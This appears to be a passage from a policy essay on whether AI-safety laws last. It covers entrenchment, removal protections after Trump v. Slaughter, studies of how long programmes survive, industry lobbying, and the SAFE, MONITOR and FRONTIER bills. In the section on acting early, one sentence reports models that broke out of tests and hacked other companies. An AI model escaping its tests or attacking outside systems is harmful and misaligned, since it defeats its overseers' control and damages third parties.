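Permit owners do not always prevail. Congress created permits to emit sulphur dioxide in 1990 but declared that they were not property, so the government could cancel them without compensation. They traded above $1,000 a ton in 2005 and were almost worthless by 2012, after new pollution rules made them unnecessary. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after it took effect and before companies could trade permits at a market price.

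The example statute doesn't give anyone an asset like this. Driving AI developers abroad would defeat its purpose, because the regulator could no longer test their models before release. The remaining option is to move the decision to another body, which P already does by letting a regulator decide which models are too dangerous.

Courts reject clauses like R* but mostly ignore functional entrenchment, and Levinson and Sachs doubt that the law has a good reason for the difference. They consider whether formal entrenchment does more harm to democracy, has fewer good uses or is easier to identify, but do not find these explanations fully persuasive. They also think that once functional methods count as entrenchment, entrenchment is hard to distinguish from ordinary politics.

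A simple majority can still undo a permit scheme by itself, as with the gravel path in the park, and this difference seems important. But the possibility of repeal does not excuse the Wisconsin law, which was meant to affect who won later elections. The freedom to repeal a law is little use to opponents if the law prevents them from becoming a majority.

### Superstatutes

Some laws are so widely accepted that few politicians propose repealing them. William Eskridge and John Ferejohn call these laws superstatutes in *A Republic of Statutes* (2010). On their account, a superstatute starts with a long public debate that involves several institutions. Administrators then find practical ways to carry it out, avoiding disasters and winning more supporters, until its principles are "beyond partisan debate". In their view, a law can be entrenched even if its details keep changing.

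McCubbins and Rodriguez (2011), in *Superstatutory Entrenchment*, reply that debate rarely produces this kind of agreement. They think it does so only under one of three conditions:

- everyone states their wishes truthfully, listens to others and reconsiders, again and again, until they agree;
- choosing a policy is very easy, and speaking and listening cost almost nothing;
- a closely connected group has very few options.

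Congress seldom meets any of these conditions. Its members bargain, and the laws they pass are usually compromises. McCubbins and Rodriguez cite the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects but, as courts read it, does not require any particular level of protection. They think moderation helped environmental laws of that period last, although partisan debate about them never stopped. They also ask how much administrators can change a superstatute before the changes amount to dismantling it.

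The theory is more useful for explaining old laws than for drafting new ones, because nobody can tell whether a law is a superstatute until it has survived for decades. The environmental example does suggest a trade-off. A law that only required developers to test their models and publish the results would probably face less opposition than P, but it would not let anyone block a release, which is the purpose of P.

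### Fixed terms and limits on removal

Congress has often tried to protect a policy by giving it to an independent agency, run by several members whose fixed terms end in different years. The law creating the agency lets the president dismiss a member early only for certain reasons, such as neglect of duty, so a new president has to wait for seats to become vacant. If an AI commission had seven members with staggered 14-year terms, as the Federal Reserve's board does, one term would end every two years, and a president who served four years would normally fill two seats.

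The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). William Humphrey was a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone closer to his views and dismissed him in 1933 without giving a reason the statute allowed. Humphrey died the next year, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled for the executor, reasoning that the commission's work was mostly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and that Congress could therefore limit the president's power to dismiss commissioners.

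In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the same commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss at will the officers who exercise it. The commission exercises that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies or takes them to court.

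Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution contains no provision on removal and that independent agencies date from 1887. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of dozens of agencies at will. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known the president would control them. But Congress could need two-thirds of each house to take those powers back, because a president would probably veto the bill. The ruling may therefore have entrenched presidential control over powers that Congress meant to keep independent.

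The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to let her stay while the litigation continues. It held that the limits on removing Federal Reserve governors are constitutional, citing the independence of the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. It also held that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, but did not decide whether the president had good enough cause to dismiss her.

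The White House has since set up a three-member committee to hear the allegations. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the hearing date as 14 December. Cook has declined to attend, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for "a predetermined decision", according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). If the president dismisses her again, courts will probably have to decide what counts as cause.

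### What this leaves for an AI regulator

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) says the Federal Reserve is the only exception so far and suggests that courts may look for similar historical precedents when they consider other agencies. An AI regulator has no eighteenth-century predecessor, and it would plainly be exercising power against a private party when it blocked a company's model. A president could therefore almost certainly dismiss its members at will. Putting the regulator inside the Federal Reserve might not help either because, as Justice Sotomayor pointed out, the majority did not explain how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble the early banks to keep its exemption.

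Existing safety regulators face the same problem. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that critics fear a president could use the ruling against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. President Trump had already dismissed one of the commission's members in June 2025.

Congress can still control how an agency makes its decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that it could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act, although either rule could slow an agency down or stop it from acting. For the AI law, the effect would depend on how P is written. Suppose a seven-member commission needs five votes to act:

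- Under the original P, the commission must find a model dangerous to block it. Three members who oppose regulation could prevent every finding.
- Under the version that forbids release until the commission has found a model acceptably safe, three cautious members could hold up a release. If the president dismissed them, only four members would remain, one too few to approve anything. The president would need the Senate to confirm at least one replacement.

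The five-vote rule therefore protects oversight only if the law also requires approval before release. Even then, it would merely delay a president with a friendly Senate.

Congress could also divide the work by setting up its own office to test models and publish the results, as the Government Accountability Office audits spending. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in HR Dive, a trade publication on employment. The office could not block a release, and its power to make developers hand over their models would be open to challenge. *Slaughter* concerns only federal officers, so a state could protect the members of its own AI commission from dismissal by the governor if its constitution allowed this.

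### How often agencies and programmes end

Government agencies are less permanent than people often assume. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that 148 of 175 US agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973, but he compared only those two dates and so missed agencies created and closed in between. David Lewis's 2002 study followed agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62 per cent of them had ended, and that changes in political control were a major cause. In later work he found that agencies insulated from the president tended to last longer. *Slaughter* has now removed one of the main kinds of insulation.

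*After Enactment* (2010) covers programmes rather than agencies. Berry, Burden and Howell expected a Congress to be most likely to end, restructure or cut a programme when its party balance differed greatly from that of the Congress that created the programme. They examined all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, and found that such changes were more frequent after control of Congress passed to the other party. Terminations rose sharply in the first year of the Reagan administration.

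Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the study showed a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. If that risk stayed constant, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would end or change within a decade. Congress may restructure a programme to improve it, so a change of form is not always a defeat.

Patashnik's own book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) uses case studies to explain why some major reforms last and others do not.

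| Reform | Original change | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Airline deregulation (1978) | Airlines could choose their own fares and routes | It lasted |
| Tax reform (1986) | Congress cut tax rates and removed many tax breaks | Later Congresses raised rates and added new tax breaks |
| Medicare catastrophic coverage (1988) | Older people got more insurance and paid for it themselves | Congress repealed most of it in 1989 |
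| Farm reform (1996) | Fixed payments replaced subsidies linked to prices | Congress restored price-linked payments in 2002 |

Airline deregulation closed the agency that had set fares, brought new airlines into the market, and led older ones to rebuild their networks around large hubs. Reversing the policy would have meant creating a new agency and disrupting the airlines' investments. The tax reform, by contrast, left in place the committees that write tax breaks and the lobbyists who ask for them. These cases suggest that a law lasts longer when companies reorganise their business around it, but they are too few to show how often this pattern holds.

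### Laws that barely passed

The best evidence on whether passing a law makes a long-term difference comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff. He collected more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided since 1900 in referendums within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. He compared the proposals that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, a method called a regression discontinuity design. A proposal that wins 50.5 per cent of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5 per cent, except that it becomes law, so large differences between the two groups decades later are likely to result from the vote itself.

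A century after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed proposals became law within the first few decades, and after that the gap changed little. The effect of passing was also more than 40 percentage points after 20 and 40 years. For proposals with over 55 per cent support, Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, since popular proposals that fail are more likely to pass later.

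These laws seem much more durable than the federal programmes, but Berry and colleagues counted a restructured programme as changed, while Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if some version of it survived. Federal programmes also usually need money from Congress, and laws passed by voters are harder to repeal in some states, such as California. Freitas-Groff found broadly similar persistence in smaller samples of state and federal legislation, although federal proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form.

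His explanation is that people stop paying attention once a vote is over. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds after a policy passed, or that policies built their own support over time. This counts against functional entrenchment as a general explanation of why laws last. It doesn't show that the method never works, because most of the policies in his sample were probably not designed to create defenders.

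The result is only partly encouraging for AI oversight. Policies were less durable when they directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the vote. AI models keep improving and developers have a continuing financial interest in the rules, so the example statute is unlikely to be forgotten as an obscure state law might be. Its opponents could also weaken it but leave a version in force, which Freitas-Groff would still count as survival.

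### Who would defend AI oversight

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger ones. Suppose repealing P would save each of five developers $500 million a year and expose each of 340 million Americans to extra risk valued at $10 a year. The public would lose $3.4 billion a year and the developers would gain $2.5 billion. But each developer would have a reason to spend millions on lobbying, while no individual would have a reason to spend more than $10. Most people would probably not notice the repeal, and those who did could leave others to oppose it.

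The law's supporters therefore need defenders who would each lose something substantial.

| Possible defender | What repeal would cost them | Limits of their support |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors, if the law requires outside audits, as some pending bills would | Fees | They want audits to continue, whether or not anyone acts on the results |
| Insurers, if the law requires developers to insure against harm | Larger claims, and possibly customers | They care about the losses they cover |
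| Developers that have already paid to comply | The advantage over rivals that have not | They would still gain from avoiding future tests |
| Safety staff at the regulator and the developers | Jobs and influence | Their employers can dismiss or reassign them |
| The public | Protection from dangerous models | Each person has little reason to organise |

An agency's employees can win in court, as when the consumer finance bureau's union blocked mass layoffs, but they cannot stop Congress from repealing the agency's powers. Auditors have more money and more clients, but they still failed to preserve all the rules that brought them work. A 2002 law required outside auditors to examine listed companies' financial controls, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies.

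Companies that have complied with a rule sometimes defend it. By 2018, American electricity companies had spent more than $18 billion to meet limits on mercury and other toxic pollution. They asked the first Trump administration to leave the limits in place, partly because repeal might have made it harder to recover the money from their customers. In 2020 the government withdrew the legal finding behind the limits but kept the limits.

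AI developers would have a weaker reason to defend P, because repeal would save them the expense of testing each new model. A concentrated industry might still support some kinds of oversight. A $20 million test is a small expense for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, but it could keep out a start-up that has raised $30 million. Large developers could therefore come to favour a predictable test they know how to pass. They would be less likely to support a harder test or defend a regulator's power to block their most profitable model.

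Insurers are probably the most promising allies, because accidents cost them money. In 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Drivers stood to gain most from the rule, but State Farm, a car insurer, had the money and the motive to challenge the withdrawal in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not given adequate reasons for its decision, and the government issued a new requirement the following year.

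An AI law could create a similar interest by requiring developers to carry insurance. Insurers would then want access to test results, and might resist cuts to the regulator that produced them. But an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. If a policy covered $1 billion, an accident that did $100 billion of damage would cost the insurer no more than one that did $1 billion, so the insurer would have little financial reason to defend the parts of the law that deal with the worst accidents.

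## What has happened to AI laws so far

Governments have been making rules for advanced AI for only about three years, too short a time to show how long such rules last. Politicians have already weakened some of these rules, mostly before companies had to comply.

### The rules adopted since 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, without needing a vote in Congress.

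The new administration kept the office that the Biden administration had set up to test models. It renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and left it in the Commerce Department. CAISI works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under voluntary arrangements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

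Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans or housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to revise it before it was due to begin in February 2026. They met in August 2025, could not agree on changes, and moved the start to the end of June 2026. In May 2026, a few weeks before the Act would have taken effect, they replaced it with a narrower one that begins in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and mainly requires companies to tell people when AI has influenced such a decision.

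The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as toys and lifts, it has moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. Amending an EU law is harder than passing an ordinary statute in most countries. The European Commission has to propose the change, and then the elected Parliament has to approve it, along with at least 55 per cent of the member governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. These requirements did not prevent the delays, because the Commission, the Parliament and the member governments all wanted them.

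The Act's rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developers of these models and order them to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Of the powers now in force, this is the closest to P, the example statute's ban on releasing models that a regulator has found unacceptably dangerous.

California's governor vetoed a demanding AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives nobody the power to stop a release. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December,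 after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's.

| Rule | Adopted | What happened next | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Gone, though the testing office survives |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | One delay, then a narrower replacement | Replacement begins in January 2027 |
| EU high-risk duties | 2024 | Postponed by 16 months, or by 12 for AI built into products | Begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
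| EU rules for general-purpose models | 2024 | Began on time | In force |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Began on time | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Lost its ban on dangerous releases | Begins in January 2027 |

Biden's order is the only one of these that a government cancelled after companies had begun to comply. Colorado, the EU and New York changed duties in their laws before those duties took effect. At that stage, a law's opponents already know what it will cost them, but it has few defenders, because no auditor has been paid and no company has rebuilt its procedures around it.

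Another possible explanation is that SB 53 requires little of a handful of rich companies, most of which already published safety plans, whereas the Colorado Act and the EU's high-risk duties would have applied to many ordinary businesses. Six cases are too few to separate the two explanations. New York's experience is the least encouraging for P, because the RAISE Act also covered only a few developers and still lost the clause that resembled P.

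### Attempts to block state laws

Congress has passed no comparable law, but members have repeatedly tried to stop the states from passing theirs. The 2025 budget bill that would have abolished the audit regulator also contained a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The House passed the bill in May. Senators then made the ban a condition of federal broadband funding to get round the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budgetary provisions out of such bills. A compromise that shortened the ban to five years collapsed within days, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, voted to remove it once he had lost.

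Supporters next failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so those laws stayed in force unless a judge ruled otherwise.

The next attempt to preempt state laws also proposed federal rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois by making similar duties national. Brad Carson, a former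 congressman who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected that this turned minimum requirements into a maximum. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the bill would have stopped states only from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for frontier models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a group of senators was negotiating a bill in September that would both give the federal government power to block models and override state law. By December, none of the three main bills would preempt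 stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift".

Preemption affects how durable AI oversight is, as well as who carries it out. Suppose Congress passes a federal law that displaces California's, and the next president stops enforcing it. The federal duties would go unenforced, and California would be barred from reviving its own. The June draft partly addressed this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules too. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this as a way to keep enforcement from depending on the federal government alone.

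The same draft had a sunset clause that fits badly with its sponsors' aims. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that an AI framework must be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress". Yet Broadband Breakfast reports that the transparency and auditing duties and the freeze on state powers would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Opponents could therefore have ended the duties without a repeal, because 41 senators could have blocked the renewal.

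### The three bills of late 2026

The bills now under discussion are much closer to the example statute. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the July version still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so all the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in January.

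All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, but they divide the work differently.

| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by blocking its release or by emergency order | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order in the July version |
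| Who would test it | Government evaluators inside the companies | Licensed private organisations | Licensed private organisations |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Approval before each release | No |
| If officials do nothing | Release can go ahead | Release has to wait | Release can go ahead |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

SAFE is the most ambitious. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require specific levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

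SAFE's weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other duties would begin after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues object that AI is moving too fast for such a wait. Events in Colorado, Brussels and New York suggest that the wait would also be politically risky. If Congress passed SAFE in June 2027, most of its duties would begin in December 2028, a month after the next presidential election and a month before the winner took office. Opponents could spend the whole campaign demanding a delay, and the law would still have hardly any auditors, staff or compliant companies to defend it.

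Funding is another weak point. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and gave it some power to charge fees, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The July FRONTIER bill was weaker still. It required its new office to write three sets of rules within 180 days but gave it no appropriation, no special authority to hire and little power to charge fees, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The office would depend on yearly appropriations.

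### What a hostile successor could do without a new law

The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July version, shows how much a later administration could undo by itself. The bill's main official is an under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, with no vote in the Senate. A new president could therefore install a new Secretary, who could install a new under secretary. Between them they could:

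- decline to issue any emergency order;
- license undemanding auditors, or delay licensing any;
- decide that a model's risk is acceptable, which under the bill means that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks;
- exempt more models by raising the threshold of computing power.

The last of these works in only one direction. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets the under secretary "increase" that figure by regulation, but gives no power to lower it. Raising it to 10²⁸ would exempt models trained with up to a hundred times as much computing power as the original limit, and a later under secretary would struggle to find the authority to reverse the change. As safeguards, the under secretary must choose the figure best suited to covering models that present a catastrophic risk, invite public comment, and wait 180 days before the change takes effect.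 A court could strike down an increase that ignored the evidence.

SAFE's evaluators would be as vulnerable to a hostile Secretary as FRONTIER's under secretary, since the Secretary could send people who asked few questions. SAFE's liability rules are sturdier, because a company could sue a developer whose model had damaged its systems, regardless of the Commerce Department's position. MONITOR has the best protection against neglect. If the regulator did nothing, no developer could release a model, including those who had lobbied for a weaker regulator. A hostile official could easily approve every model, but would have to sign each approval, leaving a record for the press and perhaps a court to examine.

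State law is the only part of the system that no federal official could switch off. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs describing SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". If federal oversight were switched off, the states could for now replace only part of it, because the laws of California and New York require reports but don't give either state the power to block a model.

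### The Super Intelligence Force

The federal government already does some of what these bills propose, without a statute written for the purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusual abilities in computer security, and the Trump administration began to take a closer interest in new releases. In an executive order of 2 June, the administration set up voluntary reviews and denied creating any "mandatory governmental licensing". Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls. It had to use an export law to shut models down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing.

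In October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hashim and colleagues report that the force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Most of the duties in SAFE would take 18 months to come into effect, so the executive branch is moving much faster than SAFE would.

The Force is no more durable than Biden's order. It rests on the same kind of authority, so Trump could end it with a signature at any time, as could a new president in January 2029. Its powers come from export laws, which Congress wrote to control what leaves the country, and a court might doubt that they cover a release to Americans. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, and an arrangement of this kind does depend on the president to keep it in place.

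Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, approves of the administration's informal testing but wants a statute to "firm it up". The Force could make passing one easier, because developers that have already hired auditors would pay less to comply with a law requiring audits. But the Force could equally persuade members of Congress that the problem is already under control.

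### The argument for acting early

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the MONITOR Act's sponsor writes that Congress failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. Behind this kind of appeal there is usually an argument about power:

1. AI companies' economic and political weight will grow.
2. That weight will weaken any regulation that Congress passes later.
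3. A law passed early would survive it.
4. Therefore Congress should act soon.

The evidence for the first premise is good. OpenAI spent about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and colleagues expect AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed what was spent in the 2026 midterms. Dependence may matter more than donations, because once hospitals, banks and government departments run on a company's models, an order to withdraw one also hurts its customers, who will complain to their representatives. Not all of the industry's money opposes regulation, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates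 who favour AI safety rules.

The second premise fits the events of the past eighteen months less well. The companies grew and spent more, yet the bills became stronger. In May 2025 the House voted to suspend state AI laws for a decade without replacing them. The federal draft of June 2026 provided for transparency and audits. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance because of its preemption clause. A new text in July added emergency powers, and Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to Capitol Releases. Hashim and colleagues now rate SAFE and MONITOR as even stronger. A likely reason for the stronger bills is that AI frightened people. Jacobs, for example, justified SAFE by pointing to models that had broken out of tests and hacked other companies.

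But introducing a bill takes little effort. In 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, and Congress did not pass it. As recently as September, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies "can self-regulate", and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was unsure whether his own AI bill would gain support. In contrast to the bills, Colorado, the EU and New York all retreated on the laws they enacted. Industry pressure may have less effect on whether members propose strong rules than on which rules pass and when they start. This evidence makes the premise plausible, but public alarm can outweigh the companies' influence for a while.

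AI companies also influence early laws. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). In June, OpenAI had published its own plan for what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the states' existing laws into federal law and then preempt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

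Two older American laws give conflicting evidence about whether an early law would last. In 1996, when the commercial internet was tiny, Congress passed section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress added one significant exception in 2018, but the law has otherwise survived the growth of some of the largest companies in the world, partly because those companies defended it. If early laws last only when the industry likes them, the third premise fails for P.

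Drug regulation is the better precedent. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug was safe, but the drug could go on sale if the agency did not object in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress made companies wait for the agency's approval. The industry was far bigger and richer by then and has grown enormously since, but the requirement remains. The 1938 law was weaker than MONITOR, and the thalidomide disaster gave Congress a reason to strengthen it.

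So the third premise is true of only some laws, and nobody can be sure whether P would be one of them. A simpler reason to act early, which does not depend on predicting the companies' power, is that laws are hard to repeal. Supporters of a new AI law must find 60 votes in the Senate and a willing president, and once it has passed, its opponents normally need the same to repeal it. Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums suggests that this advantage can last for decades, though it may be smaller for a law that attracts as much attention as this one would.

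### The risk of fixing mistakes in place

The same advantage protects bad provisions. In 1986 Congress passed an electronic privacy law that let investigators obtain emails without a warrant once they had been on a company's computer for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive, and members assumed that anyone who left an email there that long had abandoned it. Within twenty years people were keeping their email online indefinitely. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant anyway, which made changing the law somewhat less urgent. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require a warrant, but the Senate never passed the bill, and the 180-day rule is still in the statute.

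AI law's version of the 180-day rule may already exist in the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which appeared in Biden's 2023 executive order, California's SB 53 and the July FRONTIER bill. The threshold is a rough guess at how much computing power a model needs before it becomes dangerous. If developers learn to get the same abilities with a tenth of the computing power, dangerous new models will fall below it. The EU uses a lower threshold, 10²⁵, for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can raise or lower that threshold without amending the Act, and an American regulator needs the same power.

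A weak law can also reduce the political will to pass a stronger one. Hashim's main fear about the Anthropic draft was that it could "slam" the window for AI policy shut. The history of drug regulation suggests that a weak law can be strengthened later, but Congress did so only after a second scandal, and a second AI disaster might be much worse than the first.

The harm from an early mistake depends largely on whether the law preempts the states. If Congress passes a weak transparency rule without preempting them, California can pass a stronger one the next year, and Congress can copy it if it works. If the rule does preempt them, only Congress can correct it, and 41 senators can block the correction.
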